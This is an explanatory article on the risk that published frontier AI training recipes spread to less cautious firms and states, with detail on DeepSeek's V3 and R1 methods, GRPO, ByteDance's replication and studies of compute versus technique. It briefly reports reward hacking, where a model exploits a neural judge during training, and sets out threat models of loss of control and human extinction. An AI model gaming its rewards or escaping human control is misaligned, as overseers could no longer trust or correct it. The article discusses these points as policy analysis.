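# Proliferation of Frontier AI Training Methods to Less Cautious Developers and States

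## What counts as a training method, and the argument for withholding it

A training method, or recipe, is the know-how for producing an AI model: the model's architecture, the preparation of its data, the training algorithms and their settings, and the engineering practice that keeps a large training run going. AI laboratories have long published much of this know-how in scientific papers. Some people who worry about catastrophic accidents want the leading laboratories to stop publishing it. They argue that a published recipe helps every other firm and government that wants to build equally powerful systems, including those that would take less care. The dispute concerns the frontier, the highest level of general AI capability reached at a given time.

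### How developers make a frontier model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network makes fewer mistakes on the examples it is given. The finished weights are the model, and anyone who has them can run it without doing any training. Most frontier models share one architecture, the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the most relevant parts of an input.

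The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first gather data from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and adjust the mix of topics and sources. The model then goes through billions or trillions of examples of general data in pretraining, the large first stage of training. A language model learns in this stage by predicting the next piece of text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

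Post-training refers to the later stages of training, which shape a model's skills and behaviour. Developers may continue training on chosen examples of a task, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on an automatic check, such as testing whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs correctly. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Since January 2025, according to the same report, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. A training recipe therefore now includes much more than the design of the network.

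Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Know-how can partly replace compute. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a method needs to reach a given capability, so a developer who learns a method twice as efficient can train an equally capable model with half the compute, or a stronger one with the same compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Much of the effort goes into engineering. Developers must split one computation across thousands of chips, keep it running when hardware fails, and notice early when a run has gone wrong.

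### Recipes, weights, chips and people

For questions about proliferation, it helps to ask what passes from one developer to another and what the recipient can then do. Writers on AI policy often instead sort the inputs to AI development into an "AI triad" of data, algorithms and compute, as Kembery (2024) does in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*.

A recipe lets its recipient make models, including ones that the original laboratory never made. It also spreads easily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that knowledge of algorithms is a non-rival good, meaning that any number of people can use it at once. Another copy also costs almost nothing. But to produce a model, the recipient still needs chips, data and people who can follow the recipe.

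A model's weights are the finished product of training, and anyone who has them can run the model at once, adapt it with a little further training, and use its outputs to teach another model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer cannot recall it, and users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a model that stays on the developer's servers. But weights contain no account of how to build a stronger successor, and a company can release them while keeping its training methods secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged 30.

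Chips supply the computing power for a training run, whatever method it uses. They are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, and Kembery notes that this makes them far easier for governments to trace and restrict than ideas.

Staff know training recipes and much that nobody wrote down, such as which experiments failed and what a healthy training run looks like. Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns among the important ways ideas spread between laboratories. A new hire helps only one employer, whereas a paper helps every reader, but the hire can answer questions.

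### The argument and the evidence that would test it

In the argument for withholding recipes, a fatal error is a developer's mistake that causes a catastrophe reaching far beyond the developer, such as lasting loss of control of an AI system.

1. Publishing a training method enables other competent developers to reproduce it.
2. Methods are a real bottleneck: some developers lack the know-how more than they lack chips, data or money.
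3. Publication therefore enables more developers to reach dangerous capability, or to reach it sooner.
4. Some of these added developers are less cautious than the current leaders. They accept a higher chance of a fatal error, or they test and safeguard less.
5. One developer's fatal error harms everyone.
6. Publication therefore raises the risk of catastrophe.

Replication is the natural test of whether a paper transfers a method. An outside team works from the published text, and observers record how close it comes to the original result, how long it takes and how much it has to guess. The Chinese company DeepSeek's papers are an obvious test case.

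One could test whether methods are a bottleneck by comparing developers who have similar amounts of compute but different know-how. If their models perform about equally well, unpublished methods cannot matter much. Bostrom described the opposite extreme, in which all developers have the same algorithms and differ mainly in computation and data. If rivals would discover a method themselves in four months, withholding it delays them by only four months.

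Counting the developers that would gain a capability because a training method was published is harder than counting AI companies. The count includes only developers that already have the chips, money and staff, and lack only the method. It excludes those that would get the same capability anyway through distillation, open weights or theft.

Caution is difficult to observe from outside, though safety policies, testing before release and records of past incidents give some indication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, documents in which a developer describes how it will manage risks as its models improve. Such a document is evidence of what a company has promised, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival were about to catch up. To support the claim that publishing training methods adds careless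 firms to the frontier, the evidence also has to concern firms that are not already there.

Nobody has observed a fatal error of the kind the argument describes, so the evidence on that point is indirect. For risks from future capabilities, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. It judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape all human control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Barnett and Scher (2025) are much more alarmed. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they treat loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon, and think it would probably end in human extinction. Readers who expect such failures to stay small and local will reject the argument at this point, even if they accept the rest.

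Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion follows only with other things equal. Publication can also lower risk, for example by letting outsiders find flaws or by spreading safety techniques, so the argument holds only if the added danger outweighs these benefits. The size of each effect matters too. If a published recipe takes a careless rival to a dangerous capability in 12 months, and the rival would have got there alone in 14, publication has brought the danger forward by two months, however careless the rival is. A related idea, the unilateralist's curse, is that a harmful act becomes more likely as more agents are able to take it alone.

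### Why the argument does not need misuse

The argument for withholding training methods doesn't require anyone to intend harm, although debates about AI proliferation often focus on terrorists and criminals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, from malfunctions, which include loss of control. The argument depends only on malfunctions. It applies even to a well-intentioned developer that misjudges how its system will behave or decides that another three months of testing would cost too much.

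This changes which safeguards are relevant. Filters that refuse dangerous requests and checks on who may use a model are aimed at customers, so they do little about a failure inside the developer's own project, which could come before any customer has access. It also changes which recipients matter. A small criminal group cannot afford a frontier training run, so the main concern for misuse is access to a finished model's weights. The developers who might make a fatal error are well-funded firms and states, which can buy or build much of what they need but may lack the training recipe.

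The boundary between misuse and accident is not always clear. Barnett and Scher, for example, include under "misuse" cases where incautious actors cause catastrophe by accident. An argument that leaves out malicious use and rests only on fatal errors also cannot draw on some of the firmest evidence of harm from AI. Criminal groups and attackers with links to states already use general-purpose AI in their operations.

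### Where the idea came from, and how laboratories came to publish less

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when the spread of true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom separated data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for a capable developer to work out the details. A full training recipe resembles a data hazard, and the bare news that a technique works resembles an idea hazard. Showing that something is possible sometimes helps others repeat it, so a laboratory that withholds its paper but sells the model still reveals that its results can be achieved.

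Bostrom's typology also contains an early version of the distinction between accidents and attacks. An "enemy hazard" arises when information strengthens an adversary. A "development hazard" arises from progress in a field, regardless of any particular rivalry, and covers both technologies likely to cause a severe accident and those that many people could abuse. But Bostrom also cautions that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, that clumsy suppression can draw attention to a secret, and that restrictions on information have often served special interests.

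Six years later Bostrom applied this kind of thinking to AI. If developers share their algorithms, more of them will be close to the front when very advanced AI arrives, and the leader will find it harder to slow down. Suppose making a system controllable takes six months of extra work after everything else functions. In a tight race, a team that does this work may lose its lead to a less careful one, and a large enough pool of competitors will probably include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The argument above descends directly from this one, but Bostrom did not reject openness outright. He favoured sharing safety techniques and thought outsiders might correct a laboratory's optimism about its own systems. A project could also start open and close later, since its early findings would have spread by the critical time anyway.

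Many people at the time feared secrecy more than openness. Krakovna's *Clopen AI* (2016) described disagreement about openness inside and outside the AI safety community, and a widespread fear of concentrating the power to create general AI in a few hands. OpenAI promised at its founding in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, partly because the researchers they wanted to hire cared about publishing. Shevlane's dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the field, describes a norm that researchers promptly release the software behind their papers.

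OpenAI departed from that norm with its language model GPT-2, releasing smaller versions before the full one because of concerns about risks to society, largely from misuse such as machine-written fake news. Outsiders, including an undergraduate student, replicated the model anyway. OpenAI then offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an online interface that let people use the model without having its weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI and much of the industry kept weights closed and training procedures secret from GPT-3 onwards.

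Much of the withholding since then has been for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing to keep a competitive edge, according to the summary in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) adds that the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Google researchers had introduced the transformer in a public paper in 2017. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one current researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general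 use now."

Broader figures offer some support for this. Wan and colleagues found that the average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models and with what effect. The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the index changed its indicators and added companies between the two years. Some declines in disclosure are clear without the scores. AI21 Labs, for example, reported training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

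Laboratories may also withhold the models themselves. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. One participant thought a company would hold back its strongest base model, partly for fear that rivals would distill it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it instead.

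## DeepSeek's published recipes and how others reproduced them

DeepSeek went against the trend towards secrecy. In December 2024 it released the weights of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, with a long paper on how it had built the model. In January 2025 it did the same for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose recipe OpenAI had kept secret, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, so the two papers together cover the training process from raw text to a model near the frontier at the time. Other teams' attempts to follow the papers test whether publication lets competent developers reproduce a result.

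### The design of V3

V3 is a transformer with 671 billion parameters (weights), but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. V3 uses fewer parameters per token because it has a mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary transformer passes every token through the same large block of calculations in each layer. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek split that block into 257 smaller ones, called "experts". One expert processes every token. A routing component scores the other 256 and sends the token to the top eight. This lets the model hold a great deal of knowledge while doing about as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model.

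If the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold the other experts sit mostly idle. Earlier designs discouraged this with a penalty in the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's routing score, lowering it after a step in which that expert received too many tokens and raising it after a step in which it received too few. The report gives the size of the adjustment, which was 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion tokens of training and zero after that.

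DeepSeek also compressed the attention mechanism, mainly to make the model cheaper to run. As a transformer generates text, it uses information from every earlier token, and it keeps two sets of numbers per token in memory to avoid recomputing them. For a long text, these numbers take up a lot of memory. V3 stores a much smaller compressed record and reconstructs what it needs from that. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) puts the reduction in memory at up to 93.3%. Lower running costs also help with training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of practice answers.

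The third saving came from using less precise numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy multiplication in an 8-bit format, FP8, instead of the usual 16-bit format, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits can represent only a few distinct values, so one unusually large number can make the numbers scaled with it lose detail in rounding. DeepSeek limited the damage by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. It also found that Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products. This produced errors of nearly 2% in one preliminary test, so DeepSeek moved the running totals to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 elements. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run. Readers of the report can apply the fix without having to discover the fault themselves, whereas this sort of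 practical knowledge otherwise spreads when staff change jobs.

DeepSeek disclosed much less about its data. The report lists learning rates and batch sizes for each phase of pretraining, but it describes the 14.8 trillion training tokens only in general terms. It states that they include more mathematics, programming and languages than the previous model's data, without giving proportions. Anyone repeating the pretraining would have to assemble a comparable dataset independently.

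DeepSeek had also learned from other people's papers. Mixture-of-experts models predate the company, and V3's technique of predicting two tokens at a time builds on a method that Gloeckle and colleagues published in 2024.

### R1-Zero and rewards that a program can check

DeepSeek's second paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes two reasoning models. To train the experimental one, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to V3's base model. It skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual first step in post-training, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer, but gave it no guidance on how to reason.

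Two simple rules supplied the rewards. An accuracy rule compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran a program against test cases. A format rule checked that the reasoning appeared between the right markers. DeepSeek chose not to use a second neural network as a judge, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses over a long training run, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the judge would also have taken more compute.

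The main test was AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. R1-Zero's average accuracy over many attempts at each problem rose from 15.6% at the start of training to 71.0% at the end, according to the January paper. An expanded version, which *Nature* published in September 2025, gives a final score of 77.9%. The answers grew much longer during training, and words that suggest checking, such as "wait" and "verify", became five to seven times more frequent. But R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read, and it mixed Chinese with English.

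### Group relative policy optimization

A reward is a number that a training algorithm converts into changes to the model's weights. For this step, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which it had published eleven months earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017.

PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward a half-finished answer will earn. This takes a lot of memory, and the prediction is difficult when a model reasons at length, since it may later reject what it has written. GRPO removes the second network and instead compares each answer with other answers to the same question. This means a developer has to keep two copies of the model in memory instead of three, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*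 (2025).

One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The current model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm calculates the advantage of each answer, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

   advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

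4. The algorithm changes the weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage become less likely.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

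A correct answer counts for more when it is rare. With one correct answer out of eight, that answer's advantage would be about +2.65 and each wrong answer's about −0.38. If all eight were correct or all eight were wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so the model would learn nothing from the question.

Two restraints keep the model from changing too fast. The first is clipping. For each token, the algorithm calculates the ratio ρ between its new and old probability, and then uses the smaller of two quantities:

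ρ × advantage, or (ρ limited to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε) × advantage

With ε set to the common value of 0.2, the algorithm stops rewarding further increases in a token's probability once it has grown by 20%. The algorithm also limits change with a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself.

GRPO is convenient, but DeepSeek's comparison suggests that a developer could have managed without it. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. If DeepSeek had withheld the GRPO paper, other developers would probably have needed some extra memory and tuning runs. The algorithm has since become widely known, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) presents the same advantage formula as background for its experiments.

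### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek trained R1, the version for ordinary users, in four stages. First, it fine-tuned V3's base model on a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. Many of these began as R1-Zero outputs, which human annotators and V3 rewrote in a more natural style. Second, it applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Third, it used the resulting model to write about 600,000 samples of correct reasoning, added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual answers and other material, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole set. Fourth, it applied more reinforcement learning, combining the checkable rewards with neural networks' scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. It used those scores for only a few hundred steps because of reward hacking.

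*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores after each stage. Codeforces is a programming competition site, and AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a comparison model.

| Model or stage | AIME 2024 (%) | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 24.7 |
| R1 after the first examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 1687 | 55.8 |
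| After fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 1746 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 2029 | 87.6 |

This extra work gained less than two points over R1-Zero on competition mathematics. Most of the improvement was in programming and in giving answers that people could use. Someone interested only in reasoning ability could have learned the main lesson from R1-Zero, whose recipe is much shorter.

### What the stated costs leave out

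DeepSeek priced its training runs at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H800 chip.

| Training run | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending V3 to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, with pretraining taking less than two months on 2,048 chips, and the cost of training R1 and R1-Zero at $294,000. Both figures understate the cost of becoming able to build such a model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its total leaves out earlier research and the experiments that tested architectures, algorithms and data. The total is also based on a rental price for chip-hours, so it excludes salaries. The R1 figure leaves out the V3 base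 model, on which R1 was built, and trial runs on a smaller model with different chips. V3's post-training looks cheap partly because DeepSeek used an early R1-type model to teach V3 to reason, and V3's total excludes the cost of that earlier model.

The costs the paper leaves out matter more to the argument about withholding recipes than the costs it states. A developer who reads the paper still has to pay for the final training run, but can avoid some of the failed experiments that led DeepSeek to this design. Nobody outside the company knows how much those experiments cost, so the savings are also unknown, but they could easily be larger than the stated $5.6 million.

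### ByteDance's replication

In March 2025, about two months after R1 appeared, a team from ByteDance (the Chinese company behind TikTok), Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong published *DAPO* (2025). The team wanted to reproduce an experiment from the R1 paper in which DeepSeek applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open-weight model from Alibaba. DeepSeek's version scored 47% on AIME 2024.

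The team reached only 30% when it followed the published algorithm. It noted that other groups had also struggled to reproduce DeepSeek's results, and suspected that the R1 paper omitted critical details. The team found several faults in its own training runs and corrected them one by one.

| Change, added to all those above it | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO as published | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off by the length limit | 36 |
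| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

Two of the changes dealt with long answers. Training requires a maximum answer length, and the team had been treating any answer that reached it as a failure. This could penalize sound reasoning just for being long, which confused the training. The team first left such answers out of the update, and later introduced a penalty that grew gradually over the last 4,096 tokens before the limit.

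The change to clipping addressed a loss of variety in the model's answers. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2% in one update, while a token at 90% had effectively no limit. Unusual reasoning steps were therefore unlikely to become more common, and the model soon wrote nearly identical answers to the same question. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 allowed the probability of rare tokens to increase more in each update.

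The change in weighting corrected an imbalance in the original formula, which averages over the tokens in each answer before averaging over the answers. A token in a long answer then counts for less than one in a short answer, so the model learns less from good long reasoning and is penalized too little for long stretches of gibberish.

The team skipped some questions because of how the advantage is calculated. As the model improves, it answers more questions correctly on every attempt and learns nothing further from them. The team kept drawing new questions until each batch contained only those the model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. This step brought the largest gain, but the team added the changes in a fixed order, and the gain from each might have been different in another order.

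The final score of 50% on AIME 2024 is three points above DeepSeek's, and the run took half as many training steps. The test has only 30 problems, so three points is about one problem, and it is safer to read the result as a successful reproduction than as an improvement.

The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* later gave the missing settings for the run that ByteDance's team had tried to match. Both teams generated 16 answers per question and 8,192 answers per round, but DeepSeek allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens against ByteDance's 20,480, so it would have cut off fewer. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy of the model with the latest one so that the penalty for drifting from it never became too strong. ByteDance's team had solved the same problem by removing the penalty. The expanded paper also credits a DeepSeek researcher, Zhibin Gou, with showing that a large clipping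 limit improved GRPO, and gives a setting of 10 for R1, far above the usual 0.2. ByteDance's researchers had independently found that the usual limit was too tight.

The omitted details therefore made a difference of 17 points, but they delayed a capable company by about two months at most. ByteDance's team then published its corrections with the training code and a set of 17,000 mathematics problems, so later teams did not have to find the faults again. To make checking reliable, the team had a language model reword the questions so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer was a fraction containing a square root, for example, the reworded question would ask for the sum of the numbers in that fraction.

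This is good evidence that a strong team can learn a method from an incomplete paper, but it is less evidence that a weaker team could. ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies, and a less experienced developer might not have recognised the faults in its training runs.

### How much the base model contributed

ByteDance's team reproduced much less than R1, repeating one stage of training on one subject, starting from a model that Alibaba had pretrained and given away. The result doesn't show whether an outside team could repeat V3's pretraining from DeepSeek's papers. That would be far more expensive and would require comparable data. By DeepSeek's own accounts, R1 and R1-Zero used only 5% of the combined chip-hours for V3 and R1.

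It is unclear whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways of reasoning or mainly makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally. V3's base model solved AIME problems in 15.6% of its attempts. If all the problems were equally hard for it, 16 attempts at a problem would include at least one correct answer about 93% of the time. The true figure would be lower because real problems vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows that a model's score can rise a long way without the model learning to solve anything it never solved before.

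In the expanded paper, DeepSeek leans towards this second view. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, which exposed the base model to many examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek denies adding them on purpose. So the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning picked out and strengthened the good ones. DeepSeek concluded that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute bring it out.

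The word "wait" was almost absent from R1-Zero's reasoning early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps. This is some evidence for the other side, but it is compatible with either view, since the model could have learned the pattern from its pretraining text.

If the base model supplies most of the ability, the recipe for R1-Zero is much more useful to a developer with a strong base model than to one with a weak base model. DeepSeek's experiments with smaller models support this, since distillation from a strong model improved a weaker base more than repeating the strong model's training method did. Reinforcement learning took Qwen2.5-32B to 47% on AIME 2024, while fine-tuning the same model on the 800,000 samples DeepSeek had prepared for R1 took it to 72.6% without any reinforcement learning.

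It is hard to attribute what followed to the R1 paper alone, because DeepSeek released R1's weights at the same time, along with six smaller models distilled from R1. A developer who wanted a good small reasoning model could download one of these, or use R1 to generate new training examples, without understanding GRPO. If DeepSeek had published the weights but withheld the paper, many developers would still have gained most of the benefit. The paper mattered most to developers who had their own strong base model and wanted to go beyond R1.

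### What later Chinese reports disclose

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, continued the practice of publishing detailed reports. *Kimi K2* (July 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Its main contribution to pretraining was a new optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Moonshot reported that, with this optimizer, the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in training error, which can ruin an expensive run.

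The K2 report also addressed a problem that DeepSeek had not solved. R1 was not much better than V3 at practical software engineering, because checking each attempt took so long that DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks. Moonshot described a large system for generating examples of agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and a reinforcement learning stage in which K2 practised in real and simulated environments. *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) described methods for training on text and images together and for dividing a task among several agents working in parallel.

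DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. The larger one, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to the data company Kili Technology. Fortune (2026) quotes DeepSeek's own estimate that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months. The company again described its architecture at length, including changes that reduce the computation needed to process very long texts. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro reportedly needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, according to the guide *Primers • DeepSeek V4*.

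DeepSeek still disclosed little about its training data. The Decoder found the V4 report vague about the 33 trillion tokens used to pretrain V4-Pro. The report describes a greater emphasis on scientific papers, more languages and examples of agentic work, but names no datasets or licensors. DeepSeek's model card divides the pretraining data into public and licensed material. By contrast, the evaluation tables in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) are detailed enough to show that on 196 easy factual questions, one way of searching the web won 110 times, lost 43 and tied 43. This difference fits Wan and colleagues' finding that training data is among the things companies disclose least.

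Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July 2026, came closer to the frontier. At launch, Moonshot promised on Kimi's website to release the weights by July 27 and to give the details of training in a later technical report. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, by the technical writer codepointer, describes that report as 47 pages long and covering architecture, data, training, serving and evaluation. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth among 580 models on its general index, with 57.1 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9, while the next open-weight model scored 51.1.

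Moonshot also released working software. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Hugging Face, lists six engineering repositories under licences that let almost anyone reuse the code. They include a library for spreading experts across many chips and the platform of isolated virtual machines in which K3 was trained on agentic tasks during reinforcement learning. A team training a similar model can start from this code and skip much of the rebuilding that ByteDance's researchers had to do from the R1 paper. K3's weights carry a more restrictive licence.

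## How much frontier capability depends on unpublished methods

A developer's model may beat its rivals' models because the developer used more compute or because it knows techniques that the others don't. Keeping techniques secret slows rivals only to the extent that those techniques explain the lead. Outsiders cannot inspect secret techniques, so researchers estimate their value by looking for developers whose models perform better than expected for the amount of compute used to train them.

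### Separating compute from technique

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took this approach with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, after correcting for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

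ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the log-odds of the score. It stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 55%. The right side divides each model's result into a constant and four other parts.

- The compute term measures the benefit of scale. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to take a score from 50% to about 69%.
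- The period effect measures how far the whole field improved at a given level of compute. The study divides its data into three periods of roughly equal length.
- The developer effect is the "secret sauce" of the title. It gives each of ten well-known developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, a constant advantage or disadvantage relative to small developers.
- The model effect is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

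Each of these effects corresponds to a multiple of compute. The effect for the last period is 0.692. Dividing it by β (0.789) gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, so developers in the first period needed about 7.5 times as much compute as developers in the last period to reach the same score.

### Results at the frontier and below it

To study the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. To study efficiency, they compared two models that scored just above 15%, Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B. Minitron used about a fiftieth as much compute as Flan-UL2. The table shows how much each part of the equation contributed to the change in log-odds.

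| Contribution to the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, before rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute accounts for more than the entire performance gain at the frontier. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and compute's share of each model's performance was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares are the basis for the study's main finding that compute explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance.

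Among the small models, shared progress and the developer's own technique contributed about equally, and together they made up for the fiftyfold drop in compute. Nvidia and Microsoft got the most from their compute, about 61 times as much as small developers, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for compute, period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Teams in the same company can usually share their secrets, so much of that spread probably comes from specialisation, distillation or experiments that went badly.

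A technique that cuts compute needs tenfold saves the same multiple at any scale. At the frontier, that saving looks small beside a 5,000-fold increase in compute. Below the frontier, where developers differ in how cheaply they reach a fixed score, it matters a great deal, because a poorer developer could replace a $100 million training run with a $10 million one. That developer would still trail a leader with the same technique and ten times the budget.

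The argument for withholding recipes is about dangerous capability, which does not depend on how a system compares with the frontier. A system that is dangerous when the leader first builds it is still dangerous when a follower builds it more cheaply two years later, so the results for small models matter to the argument at least as much as the results for the frontier. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets catch up. It assumes for simplicity that new techniques benefit everyone, but acknowledges that catch-up could slow substantially if leading companies keep their innovations secret.

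A poorer developer may also gain less from the same technique. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed techniques from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most techniques reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their value hardly varied with scale. The big exception was the transformer, which was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older type of network, in the smallest comparison and an estimated 77 times as efficient at 2017 compute levels. For 2023 levels, they estimated that an early version of the transformer was 352 times as efficient. The larger figures are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. If they are roughly right, publishing a breakthrough of this kind helps rich rivals far more than poor ones.

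### Weak points in the estimates

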